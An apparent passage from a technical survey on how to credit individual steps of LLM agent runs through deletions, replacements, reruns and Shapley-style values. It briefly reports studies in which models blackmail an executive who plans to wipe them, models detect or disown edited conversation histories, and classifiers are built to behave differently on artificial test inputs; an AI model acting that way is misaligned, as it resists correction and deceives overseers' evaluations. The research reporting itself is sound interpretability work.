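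Even a careful score can miss what the model reacts to. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied text that testers insert into a model's side of a conversation. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of insertions that contradicted its preferences, depending on how the insertions were made, and never flagged untouched text. Models only asked to continue a conversation almost never mentioned an insertion, so a model's silence doesn't show that it treats an edited history as its own.

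A tester who scores only the visible text can miss a clue that makes the model doubt it wrote a message. In one experiment, the testing software added hidden formatting tags to saved messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for thinking it hadn't written the messages, and removing the tags changed how often it disowned the messages.

Asking the model directly is not reliable either. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful coding transcripts, as well as other models' work. Wang and colleagues also found that models often went back to their usual answer without identifying the insertion, mainly when it argued against their preference, so a model can reject an edit without recognizing it. These tests used insertions. A deletion might leave fewer clues of style, but a missing message or an odd format could still reveal it.

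### How far a blank message changes what later steps see

*The Trace Is the State* proves a lower bound on how much deleting a message changes what later agents in a team read. Suppose one agent writes a plan and the next agent's prompt includes it word for word. The tester deletes the plan by replacing it with a null message, here a blank. The bound then applies to the difference between the prompts the next agent receives when the first agent writes normally and those it receives when the tester always supplies the blank.

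The proof measures this by total variation distance, which also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any single event. One event is therefore enough for a lower bound. Take the event that the prompt contains something other than a blank where the plan should be:

- First agent writes normally: probability 1 − π(null)
- Tester supplies the blank: probability 0

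Here π(null) is the probability that the first agent would have left the plan blank by itself. Subtracting gives

shift ≥ 1 − π(null)

If the agent leaves the plan blank 1% of the time, the shift is at least 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If it never does, the shift is 1, the largest possible value. The bound is weaker when later agents see only a summary, because some plans may produce the same summary as a blank one. If nothing later depends on the plan, the shift is zero.

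A shift close to 1 shows only that the next agent almost always reads something different from what it would have read. The edited prompt may still be ordinary. Suppose the tester always substituted one sensible plan that the agent writes once in 10,000 runs. By the same calculation, the shift would be at least 0.9999, although nothing in the next agent's prompt would look odd. A blank is unnatural because it hardly ever appears in ordinary runs.

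The proposition limits the resulting bias, the difference in the average outcome between normal writing and the blank, only from above:

size of bias ≤ (highest expected score − lowest expected score) × shift

The expected scores are those that follow from the different prompts the next agent might read. If the team's chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.6 for every prompt, the bias cannot exceed 0.2. The bias can also be zero, as in version A, where deleting the contents of the config file greatly changes what the agent reads but the agent still always succeeds. The proposition shows only that deletion can cause a large bias. Running more continuations won't reduce the bias, because they only estimate the same difference more precisely.

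### Comparing messages at one point and between points

The bias is relative to a particular kind of credit, called the advantage, which compares a message with what the agent would usually have written at that point. Let Q be the expected score after a given message:

Credit by deletion = Q(message) − Q(blank)

Advantage = Q(message) − average Q over the agent's own messages

The first quantity exceeds the second by the average Q minus Q(blank), which is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point. Deletion therefore ranks those messages correctly, but adds an offset to all of them. Trouble starts when we compare messages from different points, because the offsets differ. In this invented example, an agent chooses between two equally likely plans and, later, between two equally likely checks:

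| Message | Success rate | Success rate with a blank | Credit by deletion | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Plan 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Check 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Check 2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.25 | −0.3 |

Deletion correctly ranks plan 1 above plan 2 and check 1 above check 2, but it gives plan 2 more credit than check 1. Plan 2 was worse than the agent's usual plan, while check 1 was much better than its usual check. Plan 2 still gets more credit because the team can hardly work without a plan.

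The offset is the quantity we want if the question is whether the team needs any plan at all. Even then, it may include some confusion caused by the blank as well as the effect of losing the plan.

### How large the bias was in one team

*The Trace Is the State* also measures the bias in a team of three agents, all running on the small model Qwen3-4B. A Reasoner planned how to solve a math problem, an Actor worked out the solution, and a Verifier gave the final answer. For each of 150 problems, the researchers sampled four plans, continued each four times, and compared the average score with the score after a blank plan. The Reasoner almost never writes a blank plan, so the shift was close to its maximum throughout.

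The bias was often small or in the unexpected direction. On 52 of the problems, the plan strongly influenced the final answer and the sampled plans differed in how well they worked. The average bias in this group was 0.02, and the middle half of the values ran from −0.08 to 0.19, so on many problems the team did better without a plan. The average absolute bias was 0.20, compared with 0.135 on the other 98 problems. Some of the measured bias is chance, since a success rate measured over 16 continuations has a standard deviation of 0.125 when the true rate is 50%.

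On another 23 problems, the plan also influenced the answer, but all four sampled plans worked equally well, mostly because the team always succeeded or always failed. The bias was exactly zero on 22 of them. Using a fixed placeholder message instead of a blank made no detectable difference, which suggests that the choice between them mattered little here. However, both were unnatural, and the team was solving math problems, not using tools.

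### Artificial edits and sampled ones

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues compared artificial edits with edits the model could have made itself. They used the email scenario in which an executive plans to wipe the model, which they had tested with Qwen 32B, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. Besides blackmail, they studied whistleblowing, in which the model reports the executive's misconduct. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage it, such as doubts or questions about ethics.

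The artificial sentences were handwritten or came from another model's reasoning or the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the sampled edits, Macar and colleagues had the model generate a batch of next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. They made the edits at the five points in each piece of reasoning where a sentence had seemed most important.

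Artificial sentences mostly changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, and in no consistent direction. Sampled sentences had larger, more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen points.

Macar and colleagues also classified what the model wrote immediately after each insertion. It could ignore the sentence, acknowledge it but carry on, or change its plan:

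| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The model ignored sampled sentences less than half as often as most of the artificial ones. But in the blackmail scenario, it changed its plan only slightly more often after sampled sentences than after artificial ones. Whether a continuation is labeled as ignoring a sentence or changing the plan also depends heavily on chance. In the published examples, after the model wrote "However, that's speculative" in its reasoning, one continuation ignored the sentence and another from the same point switched to a new plan.

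On math problems, the result partly reversed. The model ignored 32.3% of sampled sentences but 9.2% of handwritten ones, and handwritten sentences changed its approach more often (64.7% against 55.1%). But sampled sentences had the highest average score for the size of their immediate effect, 3.84 out of 5 against 3.49 for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in math depends less on its context.

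Naturalness may not explain the difference in the email scenarios. The sampled sentences may have had stronger effects because they were more specific. A sentence the model generates in place tends to respond to the thought just before it, while a stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure" could refer to anything. In a further test, an agent with access to token probabilities wrote the inserted sentences. These scored as highly probable but still had weaker effects than sampled ones.

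The experiment also added sentences rather than deleting steps. It suggests that a model may disregard an edit that doesn't fit, which would make the edited content look less important than it is. A deletion that doesn't fit could make the deleted step look more important than it is if the agent becomes confused and fails, as Trae agent may have done with fragments of files.

### The earlier dispute over removed inputs

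Researchers had the same argument about image and text classifiers before today's agents existed. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of photographs with a gray square and measured how much the probability of the correct label fell. Ordinary photographs don't contain gray squares, so a drop could mean that the hidden part mattered or that the square itself lowered the probability.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed removing inputs and retraining the model, a method known as ROAR. They blanked out the pixels that an explanation method ranked as most important, in both the training and test images, and trained a new classifier. If the new classifier was still accurate, the missing pixels had not been essential. Several popular explanation methods were no better than picking pixels at random.

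Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but it tests a different classifier. The equivalent for an agent is to train a new one without access to the config file. The new agent would learn to query the documentation every time, so the effect of losing the file in version B would fall from 0.1 to 0. Retraining therefore shows whether an agent could learn to manage without the file, not how much the original agent depended on it. It also makes the duplicate problem worse, because the new agent learns to use whatever backups exist.

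In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued that when a text classifier was not trained on sentences with words missing, its output on them partly reflects accidents such as its random starting weights. They therefore included such sentences in its training from the start.

The same concern applies to agents. Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent run on the same model but failed differently after severe deletions. Trae agent tended to repeat one command, while Mini-SWE-agent often stopped without producing a patch and almost never got stuck in a loop. An agent's response to a badly damaged history may therefore depend more on the software around the model than on the missing content.

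Their solution carries over less easily. Training an agent on histories with gaps would make deletions familiar, but would probably also teach the agent to recover from them. Better recovery lowers the measured effect of every step that has a backup. Testers also usually can't retrain a commercial model this way.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defended evaluating models on unnatural inputs. Suppose a model has two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and it outputs the first. In natural cases, learning that the second input is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so the second input seems to matter. But if we change the second input while holding the first fixed, which creates a combination that never occurs, the output stays the same. Changing the inputs separately gives the correct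 answer if the question is which inputs the model itself uses, because the model has a definite output for every combination.

This argument works for a single decision by an agent. To find out which of the two sources in version A the agent relied on, a tester could change the port in one of them and see which number the agent writes. The resulting history contradicts itself and would never occur in practice, but it gives information that deletion cannot. The test can fail, because a capable agent might notice the contradiction and look for a third source.

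The argument is much weaker for credit over a whole run. Step credit concerns how a step contributed to outcomes the agent actually reaches, and an unnatural history can lead the agent into situations it would otherwise never face. A model may also behave differently when an input looks artificial. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but switched to a harmless rule on the artificial inputs that explanation methods create, so the explanations pointed to the harmless rule. The researchers designed these classifiers to deceive, but a language model that recognizes edited text could produce a similar error without anyone intending it.

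### Deletions that stay plausible

Some deletions produce histories that an agent could easily have encountered. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted a search result, the agent continued from that point, so nothing later in the history referred to the missing document. A search engine might well have failed to find that document. The edit can still be slightly odd if the engine always returns exactly ten results, since the agent then sees nine.

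An edited run is plausible if it omits an optional check that the agent sometimes skips, or if it includes a failed request to a server that sometimes times out. A tester can look for similar histories in the agent's ordinary runs. If several hundred runs contain none, the deletion probably puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation.

What counts as familiar also depends on the agent. The agents in *Memory as Action* prune their own histories as they work, so missing earlier content is normal for them. The same gap could be unfamiliar to an agent that always keeps its full history.

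Even a plausible deletion can lead a tester to underestimate what a step did. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted whole outputs at random, and the agents reread deleted file contents 1.5 to 5 times as often as contents that stayed. When Trae agent lost every tool output after two turns, it still solved 70 tasks, not significantly fewer than its usual 74.6, but its median run was 73% longer and 29 runs reached the turn limit. A tester who counted only solved tasks would have missed that the agent needed at least some of the deleted material and fetched it again.

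## How does the choice of replacement change the answer?

When a tester removes a step, the agent does something else in its place, even if that is only to go straight on to its next decision. Every ablation therefore compares the original step with an alternative, whether or not the tester names one. In *Contrastive Causation* (2005), Schaffer argued that all causal claims involve such a comparison. On his view, "c caused e" leaves out half of the claim, which in full reads:

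c rather than c* caused e rather than e*

Slightly simplified, the claim that c rather than c* caused e rather than e* is true if e* would have occurred had c* occurred. For example, whether smoking ten cigarettes a day makes lung cancer more likely depends on the alternative. It does compared with smoking none, but it makes lung cancer less likely compared with smoking forty.

In Lewis's test, we consider what would have happened if c had not occurred, but the test doesn't specify what would have replaced c. This hardly matters when Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, because if she hadn't thrown it she would presumably have held on to it. But an agent that doesn't read the config file might query the documentation, list a folder or guess, and these lead to different results.

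Contrasts also help explain how omissions can be causes. It sounds odd to say that a gardener's nap killed the flowers, but less odd to say that they died because he napped instead of watering them. Similarly, listing a folder can cause an agent to fail only when compared with a more useful action it could have taken on that turn.

For a step in an agent's run, the comparison is

effect of a rather than a′ = E[Y after a] − E[Y after a′]

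which is the step effect that He and colleagues define, with the sign reversed.

Credit based on a difference in scores needs two scores, so a tester has to choose an alternative to the step. This is true even if the alternative belongs to our explanations and not to causation itself, as production accounts roughly hold. On their view, Suzy's rock broke the bottle whatever else she might have done. Choosing an alternative doesn't solve preemption, though. In nine out of ten runs of version B, reading the config file rather than listing a folder made no difference to success, although the port number came from that file.

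### Four replacements for one lookup

Suppose we replace the config read in version B and let the agent choose every later step again. As before, the policy reads the config file 80% of the time, and after an uninformative step such as a folder listing it queries the documentation 90% of the time. Suppose also that an agent given a wrong port trusts it 70% of the time. In the other 30% of cases it rechecks, and it finds the right port in 90% of those rechecks.

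| Replacement | Success rate afterwards | Effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation query | 1 | 0 | Was the config file a better source than the documentation? |
| Fresh draw from the policy | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 | 0.02 | Was this choice better than what the agent usually does here? |
| Folder listing | 0.9 | 0.10 | How much did it help to look up the port at this point? |
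| Wrong port | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.73 | How much harm would a false result have done? |

The effect of 0.73 has two parts. Losing the correct port accounts for 0.10, as with the folder listing. The other 0.63 is 0.7 × 0.9, the chance that the agent trusts the wrong port and would otherwise have recovered. Someone deciding how carefully to protect the config file from tampering needs the 0.73, but it greatly overstates what the agent would lose by skipping the lookup.

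The zero for the documentation query is misleading in a different way. The config read seems to contribute nothing only because the tester replaced it with a step that does the same work.

The wrong port also differs from the other replacements because it changes what a tool returned, not what the agent did. The real config file never contains a wrong port. For this reason, He and colleagues refuse to invent tool outputs. When they replace an action, they run the new one and give the agent its real output.

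In version A, the effect is still 0 whatever harmless action replaces the config read. Substituting a wrong port might have an effect, but the test would then measure how the agent handles two conflicting numbers.

### Fixed actions and average actions

Researchers faced the same choice long before language-model agents, when they trained teams of agents that shared a single score. If every agent learns from the team's score G, each one's contribution gets lost among everyone else's. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed paying each agent the difference it made:

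wonderful life utility = G(actual actions) − G(this agent's action replaced by a fixed null action)

The name comes from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man what his town would be like if he had never been born. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so any change in its action that raises its own payoff also raises the team's score.

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer also used the agent's average action as the alternative:

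aristocrat utility = G(actual actions) − Σₐ p(a) × G(this agent's action replaced by a)

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a. If G is the score of version B and the null action is the folder listing, the config read has a wonderful life utility of 0.10 and an aristocrat utility of 0.02.

Someone has to choose the null action, and a poor choice can create a situation that never normally arises, as with the blank messages in a team of language models. Aristocrat utility avoids that choice but depends on the agent's current policy. Reading the config file gets a credit of 0.02 when the agent does it 80% of the time, but would get 0.05 at 50% and 0.001 at 99%. The same read in the same run therefore gets less credit as the agent learns to do it reliably. An agent that adjusts its policy to raise this credit also changes how the credit is calculated.

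In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018), Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues used the average action in a way that avoids this problem. Their method, COMA, calculates the credit for one agent's action as

credit = Q(actual actions) − Σₐ π(a) × Q(this agent's action replaced by a)

COMA uses a neural network, Q, to predict the team's future score under each alternative action instead of running it. It keeps the other agents' simultaneous actions fixed but assumes that every agent chooses again afterwards.

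COMA doesn't treat this credit as a payoff to maximize. It uses it to decide how strongly to raise or lower the probability of the action just taken. Let b be the subtracted term and ∇ the gradient, the rate of change with respect to the policy's parameters. The contribution of b to the average update is

Σₐ π(a) × ∇log π(a) × b = b × ∇Σₐ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting the average therefore makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The same is true of a fixed null action, provided its result doesn't depend on which action the agent took.

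Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit had a short list of actions and the network could score all of them at once. A language-model agent can write almost any command, so a tester has to estimate the average score from a sample of commands.

### Replacing a step with a repair

*CausalFlow* compares each step of a failed run with a much more favorable alternative, the best of a language model's three proposed corrections. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%:

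| Task | Failed runs | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 330 | 173 | 52.4% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 488 | 201 | 41.2% |
| Questions requiring web search (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 32 | 21.9% |
| Medical questions requiring browsing (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 149 | 44.5% |

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. For the Python programs, the reported passes and failures add up to 1,011 runs, but the reported total is 947. On the math problems, requiring the agent to write its work in a structured format lowered its accuracy to 75.0%, from 88.1% when the same model answered directly. The repairs brought accuracy back to 88.1%, so the format may have caused many of the failures they fixed.

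The model that proposes corrections also sees the correct answer, though it is told not to use it directly. To test whether this mattered, Bonagiri and colleagues hid the answer on a subset of runs. On the search tasks, the share of proposals that worked fell from 62.6% to 41.4% for SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% for MedBrowseComp. It hardly changed on the math problems (where they had to use a different model for this test) and rose from 54.3% to 60.6% on the Python programs. So on the search tasks, some of a step's apparent responsibility probably comes from the correcting model having seen the answer.

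Even a successful repair made without the answer doesn't show that the original step was wrong. Suppose an agent lists one folder, lists another and then guesses the wrong port. Replacing any of these steps with reading the config file would have saved the run, so all three could count as responsible, although the folder listings did no harm. The run failed because the agent listed a folder instead of reading the config file, but the same is true of any turn it spent on something else. A repair shows where someone could have rescued the run, which is useful for correcting an agent but is weaker evidence about which step made it fail.

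Taking the best of three attempts adds another bias. If a rerun succeeds 30% of the time whatever the replacement, the probability that at least one of three attempts to correct an irrelevant step succeeds is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66. Canale and Soulis's placebo, which gives the original action the same number of reruns, would expose this bias.

### Replacing a step with the correct action

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, use corrections to produce labels for training a model that locates errors. They collected runs from six systems in which several language-model agents work together. For each failed run, a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, sees the whole run, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction and the system reruns the rest. The first step whose correction leads to success gets the label "decisive error".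 (One equation in the paper prints success and failure the wrong way round, but the text and the algorithm agree on this definition.)

Searching in order favors early steps. In the example with two folder listings, the first listing would get the label because the search stops before it reaches the second listing or the guess. Early steps are also more likely to get the label by chance, since each correction gets only one rerun. If 30% of reruns succeed regardless of the correction and the first three steps are irrelevant, one of those three gets the label 66% of the time.

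Zhang and colleagues also create failures from successful runs. They corrupt the action at a randomly chosen step, rerun the rest, and keep the run if it fails, labeling the corrupted step as the decisive error. Steps with good backups will rarely appear in this data, because the agent usually recovers from losing them. In version B, replacing the config read with a folder listing would produce a failure 10% of the time, but supplying a wrong port would do so 73% of the time. A model trained on such data may therefore get many examples of steps that misled an agent and few of steps that merely failed to help.

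The two sets of labels also follow slightly different definitions. In a run with a corrupted step, correcting some earlier step might also have prevented the failure. The search through failed runs would then label the earlier step, while the corruption method labels the corrupted one.

Together the methods produced more than 2,000 labeled runs, which Zhang and colleagues used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on Who&When, whose labels come from people. Without access to the correct answer, it found the right step in 20.7% of runs from a hand-designed team of agents and 37.3% of runs from automatically generated teams. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger general model, scored 19.0% and 38.8%. On new runs labeled by the same methods as the training data, the trained model scored 57.6% on math, 35.6% on general agent tasks and 18.9% on coding.

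The small model matches human labels about as accurately as a large one, which suggests that the training data contains useful information. This accuracy doesn't show that the labels identify causes, because the people who labeled Who&When didn't rerun anything either.

### Replacing a thought with its opposite

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tests whether an agent's written reasoning leads to its answer. An agent based on GPT-4o answers a question in steps. A second model then rewrites the first step to contradict the original, for example by denying a premise, and the agent continues from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores how similar the new answer is to the old one, from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the run counts as a violation, meaning the written reasoning did not lead to the answer.

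The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for math. In one case, the agent had to start from a premise denying human-caused climate change, and its final answer still had a similarity of 0.97 to the original. Khanzadeh concludes that in factual domains the reasoning is largely a performance and the model takes the answer from what it learned in training.

Another explanation for the high rates, which Khanzadeh partly describes, is that the agent often notices the contradiction in a later step and returns to its original view. Changing the first step gives the agent the most later steps in which to notice the contradiction. Khanzadeh treats this correction as good for accuracy but a failure of faithfulness. However, an agent that rejects a false statement may be reasoning well, and the correction appears in its written reasoning.

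The port example shows how much depends on the agent's trust in the replacement. If it trusts a wrong port with probability t and otherwise recovers with probability r, then

effect of the wrong port = 1 − (1 − t) × r

With r = 0.9, the effect is 0.73 when t = 0.7, but only 0.19 when t = 0.1. The effect would be 0 for an agent that always spotted the error and recovered, even though the original lookup had supplied the port. The effect therefore depends as much on how easily false statements mislead the agent as on the original step.

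Math problems may have a lower violation rate because the agent depends on its written steps there, as Khanzadeh suggests, or because a wrong premise is harder to spot in a calculation than in a statement about the climate. Leaving out the first thought, instead of inserting a wrong premise, could help separate these explanations.

The numbers are also uncertain. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but later refers to an audit of 30 runs with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. The rates for the three subjects can't all come from the same 30 runs, because two subjects with rates that round to 92% and 96% would need at least 35 runs between them.

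### When the policy has only one likely action

Drawing the replacement from the agent's own policy avoids corrections that depend on knowing the answer and thoughts the agent would never have had. But sometimes the agent draws the same action again, and then the rerun tests nothing. In general,

effect of a redraw = chance that the action changes × average effect when it changes

In version B, this is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. If the policy always read the config file, the chance of a change would be 0, so the effect would also be 0, no matter how badly the agent would do without the file.

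Mahale therefore interprets each effect together with how often the action changed when redrawn, and treats an effect of zero as meaningless if the action never changed. In the four-step chain where a tool call usually follows a retrieval, Mahale made the tool call follow it every time. Redrawing the tool call then never changed it, so its total and direct effects were all exactly 0, although it still determined half of the outcome. The retrieval changed in about half of its redraws, so its effect could be measured.

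Dividing a small effect by the change rate can also correct it. In version B, dividing 0.02 by 0.2 gives 0.10, the effect of the folder listing. But when redrawing rarely changes the step, it takes many more reruns. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, forcing the folder listing takes 29 reruns and redrawing takes 149. If the agent read the config file 99% of the time, redrawing would take nearly 3,000.

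A tester also has to decide what counts as a change. An agent might print the config file with one command in the original run and a slightly different command in the rerun. If these count as different actions, the change rate could be high even though the agent read the same file every time. An effect of zero would then look much better supported than it is.

He and colleagues handle this by grouping actions according to the tool and its target, such as a file. At each of 10 points across three runs of a coding agent, they restarted the agent four to six times and compared its next actions. It chose the same tool and target every time at five of the points and varied its choice at the other five, and every run included both results. In one run of 29 steps, the choice was the same every time at the first point tested, varied at the next two and was the same again at the last. Ten points are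 too few to estimate how often the choice varies, but they suggest that a tester has to check each step separately.

### Switching between redraws and forced alternatives

He and colleagues' method, SCAE, makes this check and then chooses between two kinds of comparison:

- If the agent's next action varies, SCAE compares the average outcome of reruns that start just after the step with that of reruns that start just before it. In version B this gives 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, the same as aristocrat utility.
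- If the next action never varies, SCAE forces an alternative. This is either an action on a nearby file in the code's dependency graph (a map of which parts of the code use which others) or one that opens a file known to be relevant. The agent continues from the real output, and SCAE compares the results with those of the original action.

The switch solves the problem of redraws that change nothing, but it also changes what the score means. The score compares the original action with the agent's usual behavior if the agent's choices vary, and with an action somebody else chose if they don't. One such action, opening a file known to be relevant, is close to the correct actions in *AgenTracer*. The formulas as printed also have opposite signs, so a helpful original action gets a positive score when the agent's choices vary and a negative one when SCAE forces an alternative.

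The comparison used for a step can depend on chance. In version B, the probability that all eight restarts read the config file is 0.8⁸ = 0.17. A tester who saw this would conclude that the policy had only one action, force an alternative such as the folder listing, and measure an effect of size 0.10. The other 83% of the time, the measured effect of the same step would be 0.02. With four restarts, the chance of seeing no variation rises to 41%.

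He and colleagues studied 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files that a software fix would change, in code from 12 projects. The agent could read the code but not edit it, and it found all the relevant files 94% of the time. Because so many runs succeeded, they scored each one by the share of relevant files it found instead of by pass or fail. For the step effects, they report 1,901 replays from 190 points in 38 tasks, which took 12.7 hours. (Eight replays from each point would make 1,520. The others may have come from forced alternatives.)

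Of the 190 estimated effects, 5.3% were statistically significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance alone would produce. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. In 16 of 70 runs, every step had an estimated effect of exactly zero.

The outcomes did vary, but how much they varied depended mostly on the task. After He and colleagues adjusted for the average score, the task explained 64% of the variation in how much the replays differed from one another, compared with 20% when they shuffled the tasks. A step's position in the run and the tool it used explained almost none of it. They conclude that more replays alone would probably not be enough to identify the important steps.

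That conclusion may be too pessimistic. The scores of replays from the same point had an average variance of 0.034, so an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 requires roughly 50 replays on each side of the comparison, before any correction for testing many steps. For 190 steps, this would take about five days at the speed they report, which is slow but possible. Smaller effects would remain impractical to detect, since halving the effect quadruples the number of replays needed. The task also makes large effects unlikely, because an agent that nearly always finds the right files can usually recover from a changed step.

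These effects were too weak for He and colleagues to use in checking language-model judges, which name an important step without running any alternative. In a planned comparison, the judge's pick differed from the pick based on measured effects 97.1% of the time, but they withdrew this figure as evidence because picking steps almost at random would give a similar one.

They instead tested whether the judge's choice depends on seeing how the run continued. The same judge read either the whole run and its result or only the first 60% without the result. When it read the whole run, it chose a later step in 59 of 70 cases, and its average choice moved from 21% to 75% of the way through the run. Some of this shift is unavoidable, because a judge that sees only the first 60% can't choose anything later. A judge that picked steps at random would move from 30% to 50%. The observed shift is much larger,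 so what happens later in a run probably influences which step a judge considers important.

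## Can credit be shared by testing steps in groups?

In version A of the port-number example, removing either lookup alone doesn't change the outcome, but removing both makes the agent fail. A tester can therefore detect the duplicate by removing steps in pairs as well as one at a time.

Let v(S) be the expected outcome when the run contains only the steps in a group S. The interaction between steps i and j is

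v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

where S is the rest of the run. In version A, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A negative interaction means that the steps can substitute for each other. If the agent had needed both steps, say one to find the port and one to find the server's address, the interaction would be 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

Testing steps in pairs is not always enough. If a third source also gave the port, removing any two would leave the third, and every pairwise interaction would be 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding harmful notes in an agent's memory, avoids this by measuring interactions inside randomly chosen smaller groups, some of which lack the third source.

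### The Shapley value

Training needs a number for each step, not one for each pair. The best-known way to get one comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide a payoff they earn together. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed adding the players one at a time in a random order, crediting each with the change in the payoff when it joins, and averaging over all orders. For a run of n steps, the credit of step i is

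φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of steps in the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the steps in S come before i in a random order. This order is only the one in which the calculation includes the steps, and each step keeps its place in the run.

If the two lookups in version A are the only players, they can be added in two orders. Whichever lookup comes first raises the outcome from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each lookup therefore gets 1/2, whereas the leave-one-out effect gave each 0.

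The Shapley value is the only division with all of these properties:

- The shares add up to v(all steps) − v(no steps).
- Two steps that make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
- A step that never makes a difference gets 0.
- If the score is the sum of two scores, each step's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

The write step can also be a player. If it is present, the agent writes the port it has found, or a wrong guess if it has found none. If it is absent, the settings file stays empty and the task fails.

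| Order of inclusion | Step that completes the success |
|---|---|
| Config, documentation, write | Write |
| Documentation, config, write | Write |
| Config, write, documentation | Write |
| Documentation, write, config | Write |
| Write, config, documentation | Config |
| Write, documentation, config | Documentation |

The write step gets 4/6 = 2/3 and each lookup gets 1/6. Leave-one-out effects would be 1 for the write step and 0 for the lookups.

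Repeating a lookup lowers the total credit for looking things up and raises the credit for writing, even though the agent needs the port just as much. With n duplicate lookups, the write step completes the success unless it comes first among the n + 1 steps, so its share is n/(n + 1) and the lookups divide the remaining 1/(n + 1). An agent that looks up the port once gets 1/2 for the lookup, while an agent that looks it up nine times gets 1/10 for all nine lookups together.

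A tester can treat duplicate steps as one player, but has to identify them first. With the lookups grouped, looking up the port and writing it get 1/2 each, and in version A each lookup gets 1/4. In 1977, Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value in this way to games with predefined groups.

Shares also depend on how many steps a route takes. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a medical example in which agents A and B together, or agent C alone, could reach a diagnosis worth 10 points. C gets 6.67 points and A and B get 1.67 each. Similarly, if querying the documentation took two steps (a search, then opening a page), the config read would get 2/3 and the documentation steps would get 1/3 in total, although either route was enough.

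### The Banzhaf value

John Banzhaf proposed a different average in 1965, to measure power in weighted voting. It gives equal weight to every group of the other steps:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

This equals the average effect of removing step i after flipping a coin for each of the other steps to decide whether it stays. With the two lookups alone, each again gets 1/2. If we add the write step, the write step gets 3/4, because it matters unless both lookups are absent. Each lookup gets 1/4, because it matters only when the write step is present and the other lookup is absent.

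| Number of duplicate lookups | Shapley: write | Shapley: all lookups | Banzhaf: write | Banzhaf: all lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.938 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.018 |

Under the Banzhaf value, repeating the lookup once leaves the lookups' combined credit unchanged, but further repeats soon reduce it to almost nothing. Banzhaf values also don't always add up to the outcome. They total 1.25 for the write step and two lookups, and 0.75 for three steps when the agent needs all three, since each gets 1/4. A training method would have to rescale these values, just as it would have to rescale the degrees of responsibility from formal definitions of causation.

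### When the agent needed both steps

Leave-one-out effects make the opposite error when steps are jointly necessary. If the agent needed one step to get the port and another to get the server's address, removing either causes a failure, so each has an effect of 1. The effects add up to 2, although there was only one success to explain. With ten necessary steps, they add up to 10. The Shapley value gives each step 1/2 in the first case and 1/10 in the second.

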